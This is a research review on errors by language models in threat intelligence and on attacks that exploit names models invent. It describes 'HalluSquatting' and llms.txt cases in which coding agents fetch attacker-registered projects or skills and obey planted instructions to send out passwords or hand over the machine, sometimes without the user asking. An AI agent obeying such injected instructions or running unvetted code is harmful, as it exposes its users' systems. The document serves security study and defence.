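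precision = correct items listed / all items listed

recall = correct items listed / all items that belong on the list

Suppose a report links ten IP addresses to an attack, and a model lists eight addresses, six of them correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. Low precision leads defenders to block or investigate the wrong things, while low recall leaves them unaware of addresses the attackers are using.

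*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 reports about 86 hacking groups. The models had to extract the group's name, the campaign and its starting date, the CVE IDs of the vulnerabilities exploited and the attack vector (how the attackers got in). The reports averaged about 3,000 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. Earlier studies had found a precision of 0.83 to 0.89, but on single sentences or short paragraphs.

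The paper reports an overall precision of 0.76. Gemini and Mistral each averaged 0.76 across the four kinds of detail, and GPT-4o averaged 0.70. Precision was highest for group names, at 0.87 to 0.89, and lowest for attack vectors, at 0.53 to 0.68. For CVE IDs, precision was 0.67 to 0.72 and recall was 0.87 to 0.90, so the models found most of the correct IDs but also listed many wrong ones.

A quarter of the models' answers were wrong, but the models may not have invented all of these. A threat report often mentions other groups, earlier campaigns and vulnerabilities that the attackers did not use this time, and a model that lists one of these has copied a real identifier and given it the wrong role. Mezzi and colleagues think such surrounding detail is the main reason for the errors, but they don't count how many of the wrong CVE IDs appeared somewhere in the report, so the share that the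 models invented is unknown. Checking whether a CVE ID exists would not catch the wrong ones copied from the report.

The researchers attribute the lower scores to the length of the reports. In their example, a model extracts everything correctly from one paragraph of a report but adds wrong answers when it sees the whole text. Their explanation is reasonable, but the comparison with earlier studies can't establish it because those studies also used different texts, models and questions. Giving the same models short and long versions of many reports would be a firmer test.

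### The same models without the report

Mezzi and colleagues also tested the models' memory by supplying only a group's name and description and asking for details, including the CVE IDs the group had exploited. The table compares these results with those for extraction. Neither test gave the models worked examples.

| Model | Precision with the report | Recall with the report | Precision from memory | Recall from memory |
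|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Without the report, precision fell by a factor of three to seven. GPT-4o was wrong about nine of every ten CVE IDs it listed and missed 94% of those it should have found. The models had probably seen much of this information in training, because the campaigns took place between 2008 and 2020 and the groups are well known.

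The extraction task concerns one campaign, while the memory test covers everything a group exploited. The dataset may also lack some of a group's attacks, so a correct answer from memory could be marked wrong. These factors could explain part of the gap, but the CVE scores from memory are too low for any practical use.

The models were much more accurate on broader facts. They named the right country for 70 to 78% of the groups, and the right goals, such as espionage, for 72 to 85%. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, since many articles discuss a group's country and goals, and there are few possible answers.

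Mezzi and colleagues conclude that worked examples and further training help little. For CVE IDs, however, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the precision of extraction from between 0.67 and 0.72 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Further training on part of the dataset lowered recall from at least 0.87 to at most 0.69. After this training, GPT-4o and Mistral no longer named any correct CVE IDs in the memory test.

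### Confidence and repeated answers

A security team can't check every detail by hand, so it might accept only answers that a model gives with high confidence. This works if the model is calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct.

To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

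calibration error = Σ (share of all answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model scores zero. Mezzi and colleagues could measure it only for GPT-4o, because the other two models did not provide probabilities for their answers. For CVE IDs extracted from reports, the error was 0.28, or 28 percentage points. Worked examples made the answers more accurate but raised the calibration error to 0.35. After further training, the error for CVE IDs recalled from memory reached 0.91, because the model gave almost full confidence to IDs that were nearly all wrong.

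Part of the error may come from how the researchers calculated confidence. They multiplied the probabilities of all the pieces of text in one field of the answer, which tends to give longer fields lower confidence. A list of six CVE IDs would tend to score lower than a list of one, even if the model gave each ID the same probability. A team that wanted to filter individual IDs would need a separate confidence score for each.

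The researchers also ran each request ten times with the settings that should make a model's answers most repeatable. The scores still varied slightly, by at most 0.02 for extraction and 0.06 for answers from memory. These scores are averages over the whole set of reports, which can stay almost constant while individual answers change. The ranges therefore don't show how often an analyst who asked twice about one report would get two different CVE IDs, which is the risk the paper uses to motivate the test.

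### Microsoft's test on analysts' own work

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence staff. One part measures how well models extract indicators of compromise from articles, using an answer key of 1,310 indicators. The researchers tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini they had trained further on security tasks.

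They also tested the models inside the Threat Research Agent, a system that Microsoft's analysts use. It searches for related material and checks technical details against outside sources, including VirusTotal, which collects antivirus results for files, domains and addresses. The times in the table are for the whole extraction task.

| Model | Precision alone | Precision in the agent | Seconds alone | Seconds in the agent |
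|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.824 | 0.850 | 580 | 2,286 |
| o3-mini | 0.850 | 0.886 | 7,535 | 9,517 |
| GPT-4o, trained further | 0.885 | 0.903 | 727 | 1,938 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further | 0.694 | 0.747 | 809 | 1,966 |

Without the agent, the models got between about one in nine and three in ten of their listed indicators wrong. The agent raised precision by 1.9 to 5.3 percentage points. The paper's main text reports a gain of 26 points for every model, which is impossible because three of the four started above 0.82 and precision can't exceed 1. GPT-4o's gain was 2.6 points, so the 26 may come from a misplaced decimal point.

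Even the smaller gain can't be attributed to VirusTotal alone, because the agent differs from a plain model in several other ways. Chen and colleagues also report that the agent missed more indicators in exchange for its higher precision, but they publish no recall figures for IoC extraction, so the size of that loss is unclear. A model can achieve high precision by listing only the most obvious indicators.

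In one of the errors, a model correctly copied a commit ID from an article but listed it as the SHA-1 hash of a malicious file. A commit ID is the label that the version-control system Git gives to a saved change in a program's code. Git commonly uses SHA-1 for these IDs, so both kinds of string have 40 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f, and they can be told apart only by the surrounding text. An analyst who searched a network for a file with that hash would find nothing and might conclude that the network was clean.

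The models did much worse at labelling attackers' methods using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of numbered techniques. Precision was 0.18 to 0.35 and recall was 0.14 to 0.23. In one case, a model gave the number T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control". That number is in the catalogue, but it refers to tampering with logins on network devices, so checking the number alone would not have caught the error.

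### Remembered addresses in detection rules

A model given a source can still draw on its memory. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested models that write rules for Snort, a program that watches network traffic and raises an alert when a rule matches. The researchers counted a rule as hallucinated if it contained an IP address that was not in the supplied material, or if its description cited a CVE ID or sample exploit unrelated to that material.

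When the material contained no sample exploit, hardly any model exceeded 10%, and several made no such errors. Wrong IP addresses were more common than wrong CVE IDs. The researchers suspect that the models had memorised parts of Snort rules from the web, where IP addresses appear more often than CVE numbers.

If so, the model is mixing two sources, but the user sees only one finished rule. A rule with an uninvolved network's address could miss the attack and raise alarms about that network. The count covers only errors that are easy to spot by comparison with the supplied material, so it would miss an address that appears there but belongs to the victim or an innocent third party.

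### Altered copies

Copying should be the easiest task, because the right answer is already in the request and no judgement is needed. *Trust But Verify* (Peterson, 2025) tested this by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o convert 200 indicators (MD5 hashes, URLs and IP addresses) to STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information between security products.

Every output was valid STIX, but the values did not always match the input. Gemini did better overall, though both models had particular trouble with hashes. They often left hashes out or converted them wrongly, and the errors followed no consistent pattern.

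The perfect validity score makes these errors more dangerous. A program that receives a STIX file can check that each field is present and correctly formatted, but it cannot check that a hash is the one the sender meant, so it loads a wrong one without raising an error.

One wrong character is enough to make a hash useless. The EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs detect on purpose, has this MD5 hash:

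44d88612fea8a8f36de82e1278abb02f

If a model changes the last character to "e", the result still has 32 valid characters, but a scanner that looks for an exact match will no longer recognise the file. The scanner can't search for a close match either. Even a tiny change to a file produces a completely different hash, so an analyst can't judge whether two files are related by how similar their hashes are.

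The altered hash almost certainly matches no file. There are 2¹²⁸ possible MD5 hashes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so even against a collection of a trillion files, the chance of an accidental match is about 3 in 10²⁷. The malware gets through, and because the altered hash blocks no innocent file and triggers no alert, nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

Longer indicators are more likely to be copied wrongly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model miscopies each character with a probability of 0.1% and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in a string of n characters is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for a 15-character IP address, 3.2% for a 32-character MD5 hash and 6.2% for a 64-character SHA-256 hash. Real models don't process text one character at a time, so actual errors will follow a different pattern. A hash also contains no words or grammar from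 which a model could restore a lost character.

If a model changes the last digit of an IP address, the result is usually still a valid address, often in the same hosting company's network. A firewall that blocks this address lets the attacker through and blocks another customer instead. Blocking an altered URL also misses the original, and it blocks another page if the altered URL leads to one.

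Omissions are easy to miss because the remaining entries look fine. Someone who receives 190 correct indicators can't tell from them that the original list had 200. Comparing the output with the original list would expose both omissions and alterations, but someone has to keep that list and make the comparison.

Models can also garble an indicator while decoding it. Malware scripts often hide the addresses from which they download more code, and *Model Performance and Pitfalls in Automated Malware Deobfuscation* tested whether models could recover them. Most of the false domains they returned were garbled versions of the real ones. Meta's Code Llama also filled in placeholders such as www.example1.com, and Google's Gemini Pro returned youtube.com and facebook.com. Staff would soon notice if their company blocked YouTube by mistake, but a garbled domain that nobody uses would stay on the blocklist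 unnoticed while the attacker's real domain stayed unblocked.

According to SentinelOne's *From Narrative to Knowledge Graph*, ordinary pattern matching can extract hashes and IP addresses accurately without a language model, and models are more useful for identifying the context around these indicators, such as what role an address played in an attack.

### Tests of newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or early 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from the pilot studies in *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, September 2026). The studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

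In one study, all three models preserved an analyst's findings when converting them to STIX, unlike the older models in Peterson's test. This suggests that models have become better at copying, although the two tests used different inputs, so the newer models may have had an easier task. The remaining problem was partly the reverse of the one in Peterson's test. Vasan and colleagues warn that conversion can produce files that the receiving software rejects. This failure is safer because a rejected file alerts someone to the problem.

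The models were worse at finding indicators in raw evidence. The researchers ran 49 malware samples in a sandbox, an isolated system that records everything a program does. Most of the activity a sandbox records is normal, so the models had to decide which files, addresses and other traces came from the attack. Two analysts prepared the answer key independently and settled their disagreements through discussion.

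The sandbox reports contained 1,472 malicious indicators. Claude Opus 4.8 found 365 of them and GPT-5.5 found 363, about a quarter each. Precision was 0.78 for Opus and 0.71 for GPT-5.5. The much older GPT-4o reached 0.82 in Microsoft's test, but its task was easier. An article about an attack usually identifies its indicators, while the reader of a sandbox report has to work out which traces matter. The newer models still separated malicious traces from harmless ones better than fixed rules did.

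The 25% recall is a bigger problem here than the occasional wrong entry. An analyst can remove false indicators by reviewing the model's list, but can find missing ones only by going back to the raw evidence, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the list were shared, other companies would receive only a quarter of the indicators and would not know that the rest exist.

Before companies share a threat report, they remove details that identify the victim. The models found nearly every such detail when the prompt put privacy first, but they had difficulty telling the attacker's systems from the victim's. Recipients lose an indicator if a model removes an attacker's domain, and they may block the victim if it leaves in the victim's address.

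Few specialists seem to rely on models for this work so far. Vasan and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners in five organisations, three of whom used language models to turn attack data into shareable intelligence. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited people who already did this work routinely, so the result can't be generalised to the whole industry.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) compared two generations of models on questions that analysts have to answer when investigating an attack. The newer models did better on questions about how attackers tried to avoid detection, which often involve encoded data. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored above 70% on these, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored below 55%. The newer models were not consistently better on questions about how the attackers first got in: Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 74%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 71%, GPT-5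 67% and GPT-4o 57%.

The researchers also recorded whether a model failed by using up its allowed number of steps, giving up or giving a wrong answer. A wrong answer is worse for an analyst than a model giving up, because it can lead the analyst to investigate the wrong machine, whereas giving up only wastes time.

### From indicators to whole investigations

After extracting details, an analyst has to decide what they mean, for example who was behind an attack. Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, describes an attempt to have AI agents do this, and answers the title's question with "Apparently Not". Trained analysts use structured group methods to guard against bias and hasty conclusions, but these take a long time. Dimyanoglu built a team of agents to stand in for the human analysts as a weekend project.

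One person's weekend project can't establish an error rate, and a better-designed system might have done well. But the verdict is consistent with the pilot studies by Vasan and colleagues, in which the models had difficulty supporting every claim with the evidence they were given.

Some newer tests cover both extracting indicators from a report and using them in a search. Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* has agents read threat reports, explore recorded activity and write rules that detect the attack. West (2026), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Effectiveness of AI in CTI-Driven Threat Hunting*, gave ten recent reports to GPT-4o, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. West measured how accurately the tools extracted indicators, then validated their hunting queries (searches of a company's logs for signs of an attack) in Microsoft and CrowdStrike products.

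Running a query exposes faulty syntax and references to log fields that don't exist. A query with an altered hash still runs normally but finds nothing, which is also what a correct query would find on a network the attackers had never entered.

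## Demonstrations against agents that fetch what they name

An invented package name in a chatbot's answer has no effect until someone copies it into an install command. That person may first look the name up or notice that the project's page is only a day old. An agent can write the name and run the command itself, possibly before anyone reads the name.

### From naming to fetching

A wrong name leads to harm in three steps. The model writes a name that an attacker holds, the agent downloads whatever is stored there, and the agent then runs the code or follows instructions in the files. For one request, the chance of harm is:

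P(harm) = P(model writes a name the attacker holds) × P(agent fetches it, once written) × P(agent acts on it, once fetched)

Counts of invented package names measure how often models make up names, not how often those names get downloaded. Whether a name gets downloaded depends on a person when a chatbot suggests it, and on whether the software checks the name first when an agent is used.

The third factor depends on what the agent downloads. A package's code runs as soon as a program loads it, whereas a source code project or a skill is at first just a set of files. But an agent reads some of those files to find out what to do next, and language models don't reliably distinguish text they should only read from instructions they should follow. Security researchers call planting such instructions "prompt injection". The attacker usually has to get the text to the victim, for example in an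 email or a calendar invitation, but an agent that invents an address fetches the text itself.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well an attack they call HalluSquatting works. An attacker registers the false names that models produce for popular projects and waits for agents to fetch them. The attack targets the agent itself as it carries out a request, unlike slopsquatting, which puts malicious code into the software a model helps to write. The researchers studied code projects on GitHub and skills for personal assistants.

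### Old projects and recent ones

A project's GitHub address consists of its owner's account name and the project's name. People usually remember only the project's name, so when they ask an agent to "clone" a project (copy it to their computer), the agent has to supply the owner's account name.

The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without any tools. They asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 15 projects, for a total of 9,000 answers. Five of the projects were famous and created between 2013 and 2018, and the models got 0.9% of those addresses wrong. The other ten dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects. The models got 92.4% of these addresses wrong. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the model never gave the right owner. Even the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was wrong 72.3% of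 the time.

The likely reason is that an owner's name is an arbitrary fact, like the birthdays in the theory of Kalai and colleagues, and a model's training data can't include a project created after that data ends. The only recent projects whose owners the models named correctly were created before the end of the models' training data. For the rest, the models guessed, often repeating the project's name as the owner's or crediting the project to a well-known organisation such as Microsoft.

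The comparison doesn't isolate age, however, because the old projects were also more popular. Each had at least 184,000 GitHub stars, while the recent ones had between 8,000 and 51,000. An old but obscure project might also produce many errors.

The 92% error rate overstates how many answers an attacker could exploit. Only 27% of the answers for recent projects named a nonexistent owner whose name anyone could have registered. Many of the other wrong addresses contained the name of an existing account, which an attacker can't register, and others contained a placeholder such as "username". Some of these errors led to a real but unrelated project, so the user would get the wrong code even without an attacker.

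### The same models inside an application

An application can correct a model's guess by searching the web first. In these tests, whether the application searched mattered more than which model it used.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong every time about the recent projects when it worked alone. Spira and colleagues then ran it 500 times inside Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. The agent gave the right address in 11% of runs, a wrong address that an attacker could register in 26%, another wrong address in 21%, and no usable address in the remaining 43%. They report an error rate of 82%, which excludes the runs without a usable address. The rate across all runs is about 47%.

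Cursor CLI, a rival coding agent, searched far more often. With four of the six models tested, it searched in 59 to 99% of runs, and the error rate on recent projects fell to between 1.5 and 8%. With Claude Opus 4.5, it made no errors in 155 runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched in only 31% of runs and had an error rate of 71.5%, answering correctly in every run where it searched and in none of the others.

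The wording of the request also affected whether a model searched. When the researchers told Cursor CLI to clone a project, Gemini 3 Flash searched 99% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 21%. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, Gemini searched 2% of the time and Sonnet 49%. No wording was safe with every model. A user has no reason to expect that rephrasing a request would affect whether the model performs this safety check.

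Across 1,381 runs with different wordings, the models gave the right address 93.4% of the time when they searched and 0.9% of the time when they didn't. The models chose when to search, so this was not a randomised comparison, but a gap this wide leaves little doubt that searching helps. Some of the remaining errors came from projects that share a name. For one such project, about half the answers were wrong even with a wording that worked well elsewhere, because a search can't determine which project the user means.

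### Skills with two names

The second set of tests used OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works through messaging apps and can usually run commands on its owner's computer. Users add skills from ClawHub, an online catalogue of more than 56,000. Each skill has a display title and a separate registered name used to install it. The two can differ a good deal, so even a user who copies the title from the catalogue may give the assistant the wrong name.

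The researchers asked the assistant, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install each of 14 skills ten times. It chose a name that nobody had registered in 127 of the 140 attempts (91%) and the correct name in the other 13. Another test tried only the catalogue's second most downloaded skill, with four models. None of the 40 attempts found the correct skill, and 38 produced the same false name. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kinds of error.

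These errors have little to do with how recent a skill is. Sometimes the assistant guessed a skill's registered name from its title in the obvious way, and the guess was wrong. In other cases it dropped a word from the request. The researchers traced the omission to ClawHub's installation guide, which the assistant reads before each installation. The guide repeats the word so often that models seem to treat it as filler. When the researchers asked six models for the install command without the guide, none dropped the word, although some invented other download sources.

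Searching was also less reliable here than on GitHub. Three of the skills had documentation in Chinese, and an English search of the catalogue listed none of them in its first ten results. The top result was the researchers' own entry under the false name. If an attacker has already registered the false name, a search can lead the agent to the attacker's copy.

### Fetched and carried out

To test the whole attack, the researchers registered a false name and filled it with a copy of the real project or skill. They measured how often an agent fetched the copy and how often it carried out hostile instructions they had placed in the files. The instructions led the agent to run code that sent fake passwords to the researchers' server or gave the researchers control of the test machine.

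The table covers a selection of the tests. The first six rows concern one GitHub project, and the last three concern a skill.

| Application and model | Fetched | Carried out, once fetched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
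| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The paper gives Cline's second figure as 9 of 20, but Cline fetched the project only 11 times, and the overall rate fits 9 of 11.

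Copilot Chat and Cursor CLI acted on the instructions at similar overall rates, but for different reasons. Copilot Chat fetched the false project in about a third of runs and carried out the instructions whenever it did so. Cursor CLI fetched it in 17 of 20 runs but acted on the instructions in only six of those. A better check on names would help both, but Copilot Chat also needs some protection after the download.

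Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the project's documentation right after the download and acted on it without further input from the user. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat did so only after the user asked a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. The user was still present in those cases but had no particular reason to look at the owner's name.

None of the coding assistants refused because of what the files contained, even when the malicious instructions were crude. OpenClaw did better with GPT-5.4 Codex, which read a skill's scripts first and sometimes declined to run them. The Claude models ran the disguised code every time.

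### How far these figures carry

The percentages are rough because each application was run only 10 or 20 times. The 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 42% for Gemini CLI's 4 successes in 20 runs, and 43% to 82% for Windsurf's 13 in 20. Even an application that succeeded in all 10 runs could have a true success rate as low as about 72%. The applications that scored between Gemini CLI and Windsurf could easily change order if the test were repeated.

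More runs would not correct for how the test cases were selected. All six coding assistants faced the same GitHub project, which was unusually easy to exploit. When the researchers asked six models about it without tools, a single false address made up 57% of the answers on average. For the ten other recent projects, no single address made up more than about 35%. The researchers also picked the 14 skills because their names had features that tend to cause errors, so the 91% rate applies to skills of that kind and not to the whole catalogue.

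Figures are much lower for ordinary coding tasks. Hsu and colleagues, for example, measured at most a few percent for attempts to install invented packages. Packages differ from projects, but most of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose their tasks.

The tests also did not always cover fetching and obeying in a single run. For skills, the team measured the two rates separately and multiplied them. For the GitHub project, the paper gives two accounts. Its description of the experiment says the hostile files were briefly online, while its ethics section says the team published only a harmless copy and changed the files on its own machine. The paper acknowledges that the experiments did not test the platforms' malware checks, which a real attacker would have to get past.

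The applications have also changed since the tests, so a current version of any of them may behave quite differently from the one in the table. The researchers compared two versions of Cursor CLI using the same model and project. The January 2026 version gave a false address in 65 to 75% of runs. In the April version, the rate for a direct request to clone the project fell to 5.6%, because the agent now searched 95% of the time. But when asked only to print the command, the April version was still wrong in 90% of runs.

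The botnets in the paper's title, which are networks of computers that an attacker controls remotely, are a projection, and the researchers did not build one. SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* explains that a botnet's size would depend on how often AI tools produce the registered name. It would also depend on how many people ask for the project before somebody removes the false copy, which the study did not measure. The tests show that several widely used agents would fetch a stranger's files under a wrong name and then follow the instructions in them.

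### What the companies answered

Spira and colleagues reported the problem to the companies between early 2026 and May. Most replied that it was not their responsibility. GitHub wrote that creating a project under an available name is expected behaviour. Cursor said its reward program excludes prompt injection, and Anthropic said the report concerned model output in other companies' products. OpenAI and OpenClaw also called it out of scope. NanoClaw's developers argued that their assistant runs in an isolated container, so an attack could not reach the rest of the computer.

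Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. ClawHub agreed that false names are a risk and said it was considering reserving the riskiest ones and making assistants look up a skill before installing it. It added that an attacker who registers a name must still get past its automated security review. The researchers doubt that this review is much of an obstacle. They cite one study in which simple techniques got past such scanners and another that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub.

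None of the replies, the last dated May 23, announced a finished fix. Cursor CLI improved around the time the researchers sent Cursor their report, but the paper does not link the two.

The researchers mainly propose requiring an agent to search before it fetches anything. Developers could show the model examples of searching first, or build the rule into the download tool so that the model cannot skip it. The second option looks stronger because, in the tests, whether models searched depended on how the user phrased the request. The researchers did not test either version, and the problems with shared names and the skill catalogue would remain.

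They suggest that platforms make project names unique across all owners. This would be hard to introduce on GitHub, where people routinely keep copies of each other's projects under the same name. It also would not stop models from inventing names, since slopsquatting works on PyPI, where every package name is unique.

A platform could also reserve likely false names and redirect them to the real project. Each model gave an average of about 30 different addresses for a recent project, so reserving all of them would be a lot of work. But the researchers estimate that the five most common candidates account for 24 to 84% of the false addresses, depending on the project. Reserving a few names for each popular project would remove a good part of the risk, provided the platform reserved them before an attacker did.

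### When the wrong name is in the documentation

Searching helps only if the agent finds a correct source. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Pandex reported on official company documents that contained unregistered names. Here the agent copied a name from a page it had good reason to trust, rather than inventing one.

The documents were llms.txt files, which websites publish to give language models a short guide to their content. Jeremy Howard proposed the format in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). For a software product, the file often includes installation instructions. The current version of the proposal, *llms txt*, notes that documentation platforms now generate the files automatically. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files and found that a plugin had produced two thirds.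 Many sites may therefore have a file that nobody has ever read.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the researchers examined 6,214 domains, including those of defence contractors and Fortune 500 companies. Of the 8,265 files they found there, 120 (about 1.5%) pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 8,565 files and 237 faulty references. The 237 is a count of references rather than files, and one file can contain several. The small difference in the total number of files remains unexplained.

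The researchers registered some of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when someone installed them. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. TechRadar reports a contact from a Fortune 500 company in less than an hour, followed by a few dozen more, and names Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes among the agents that installed the packages. This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the machines belonged to real companies doing their own work. But a contact shows only that the code ran. Security companies also run new packages automatically to inspect them, so a quick first contact may not have come from an agent at work.

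The possible causes of the wrong names listed by TechRadar include renamed and abandoned packages, copying errors and documentation that a model had made up. The reports don't give the share for each, so the study can't be used to estimate how often models put invented names into documents. The cause makes no difference to the agent that reads the file. Grounding would even harm the user, since the retrieved source is wrong.

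Most such files probably do little harm because nothing reads them. Ahrefs, which sells website analytics, found that 97% of the llms.txt files on its customers' sites had no visits in May 2026. Among the AI tools it could identify visiting the rest, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code was the second most frequent visitor. The risk is therefore concentrated in the documentation of software that developers use.

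Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found a case in which an attacker had already used a name of this kind to spread real malware. According to 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク*, the case involved an npm package connected with one software vendor's documentation.

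## What happens to invented package names and web domains in the field

An invented name becomes dangerous only when somebody registers it. Some researchers have registered such names with harmless content and counted the downloads. Others have waited to see whether strangers would register them. Security companies have reported malware under names that look like ones a model invented, often without testing whether any model generates them.

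### The huggingface-cli test

The AI company Hugging Face offers a command-line tool named `huggingface-cli` in a package with a different name, so the correct install command is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`. Models kept recommending the simpler `pip install huggingface-cli`, although PyPI had no package of that name.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published in March 2024, Lanyado described registering the invented name huggingface-cli with an empty package. Every new package attracts automatic downloads from security scanners and from mirrors, which copy the whole registry, so he also uploaded a package with the meaningless name blabladsa123 to estimate this background. He reported more than 30,000 genuine downloads of huggingface-cli in three months. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower figure, more than 15,000 between December 2023 and March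 2024, and adds that the role of generated code in those downloads is unclear.

Lanyado also found the wrong command in the README of a research project at the Chinese company Alibaba. A report by The Register in the AI Incident Database identifies the project as GraphTranslator. Anyone who followed the README would have installed Lanyado's package. But the command may not have come from a model, since a programmer who knows the tool as huggingface-cli could easily guess it.

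A company's build system may also fetch the same package many times a day, so the number of downloads is not the number of people who downloaded it. Comparing the count with downloads of the meaningless package can't correct for this, because no build system would request that package. Although ITPro titled its story *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*, the only person it describes taking advantage of the name is Lanyado.

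Some invented names are useless to an attacker. Go has no central registry, and many of the false Go packages in Lanyado's tests had addresses under an existing user's account or on a domain somebody already owned. Microsoft's .NET registry reserves prefixes such as Microsoft and Google, so outsiders can't publish under them.

### Wrong names in ordinary documentation

Unclaimed names can attract heavy traffic even when no model is involved. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the instructions for a database tool in July 2025 and finding that they named a package nobody had published. He then searched the instructions and scripts in npm's packages for similar commands. He registered 14 of the unclaimed names that month and had registered 128 by January 2026.

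The 128 packages drew 121,539 downloads in seven months, and three of them accounted for 79% of that total. The most popular, openapi-generator-cli, had 48,356 downloads. The real package has the same name with a publisher's prefix, @openapitools/openapi-generator-cli. People who know a command by its short name leave out the prefix, much as they might type "huggingface-cli" for a package with another name.

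Lanyado counted around 10,000 downloads a month for his package, which is of the same order. His test shows that a package name that models recommend can attract many downloads, but the models' recommendations may account for only some of them. A stronger test would trace where each person or program got the name.

### How react-codeshift spread

In December 2025, Eriksen extended the search to GitHub and kept finding commands that ran react-codeshift, the name described earlier that blends the names of two real tools. This time he could trace it to its source.

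The name react-codeshift entered GitHub on October 17, 2025, when the owner of the wshobson/agents project added 47 model-written skills in one batch. Eriksen saw no sign that a person had reviewed them. At least two of the skills, one for modernising React code and one for upgrading dependencies, included instructions for agents to run react-codeshift.

Other people then copied the project. About 100 copies kept the file in the same place, and one user put it into more than 30 projects. Somebody translated the instructions into Japanese. Another person replaced npx with bunx, a similar command that downloads from the same registry, but kept the invented package name. By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 GitHub repositories. None was a major project, and all trace back to the same batch, so the 237 repositories all repeat a single original mistake.

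Eriksen registered the name react-codeshift on January 14. The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for a new npm package that nobody uses. Such packages usually get no downloads after that, but react-codeshift had 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen attributes these 12 downloads to agents following the copied skills.

That is a reasonable explanation, but npm's download counts don't identify who made a request, so a person trying the command or a late scanner would look the same. Compared with huggingface-cli, this case has much better evidence of where the name came from but far less traffic. Eriksen also makes clear that nobody was harmed.

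### Do strangers register invented names?

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and the company Socket a list of the package names that all five tested models had invented. The next day, Churilov put the list in a public repository by mistake, where it stayed until November 7. The mistake gave Churilov a way to test whether attackers look for such lists. If they do, they should have registered more of the published names than of the other invented names.

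People did not register the published names noticeably more often than the unpublished ones. After about six months, somebody had registered 1 of the 104 published names (1.0%) and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones (1.1%). But all five models had invented the published names, which may therefore differ from the rest in other ways. For the main comparison, Churilov compared published names with unpublished names of similar length and frequency that exactly four models had invented. Strangers had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Churilov chose this comparison before checking the registries, which prevents picking the most convenient result afterwards.

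The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with a rise of more than 2.5 points. But because only about 1% of names get registered anyway, a rise of 2 points would triple the risk. Suppose publication did raise the chance for each name from 1% to 3%. The probability that nobody would register any of the 87 names is then:

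0.97⁸⁷ ≈ 7%

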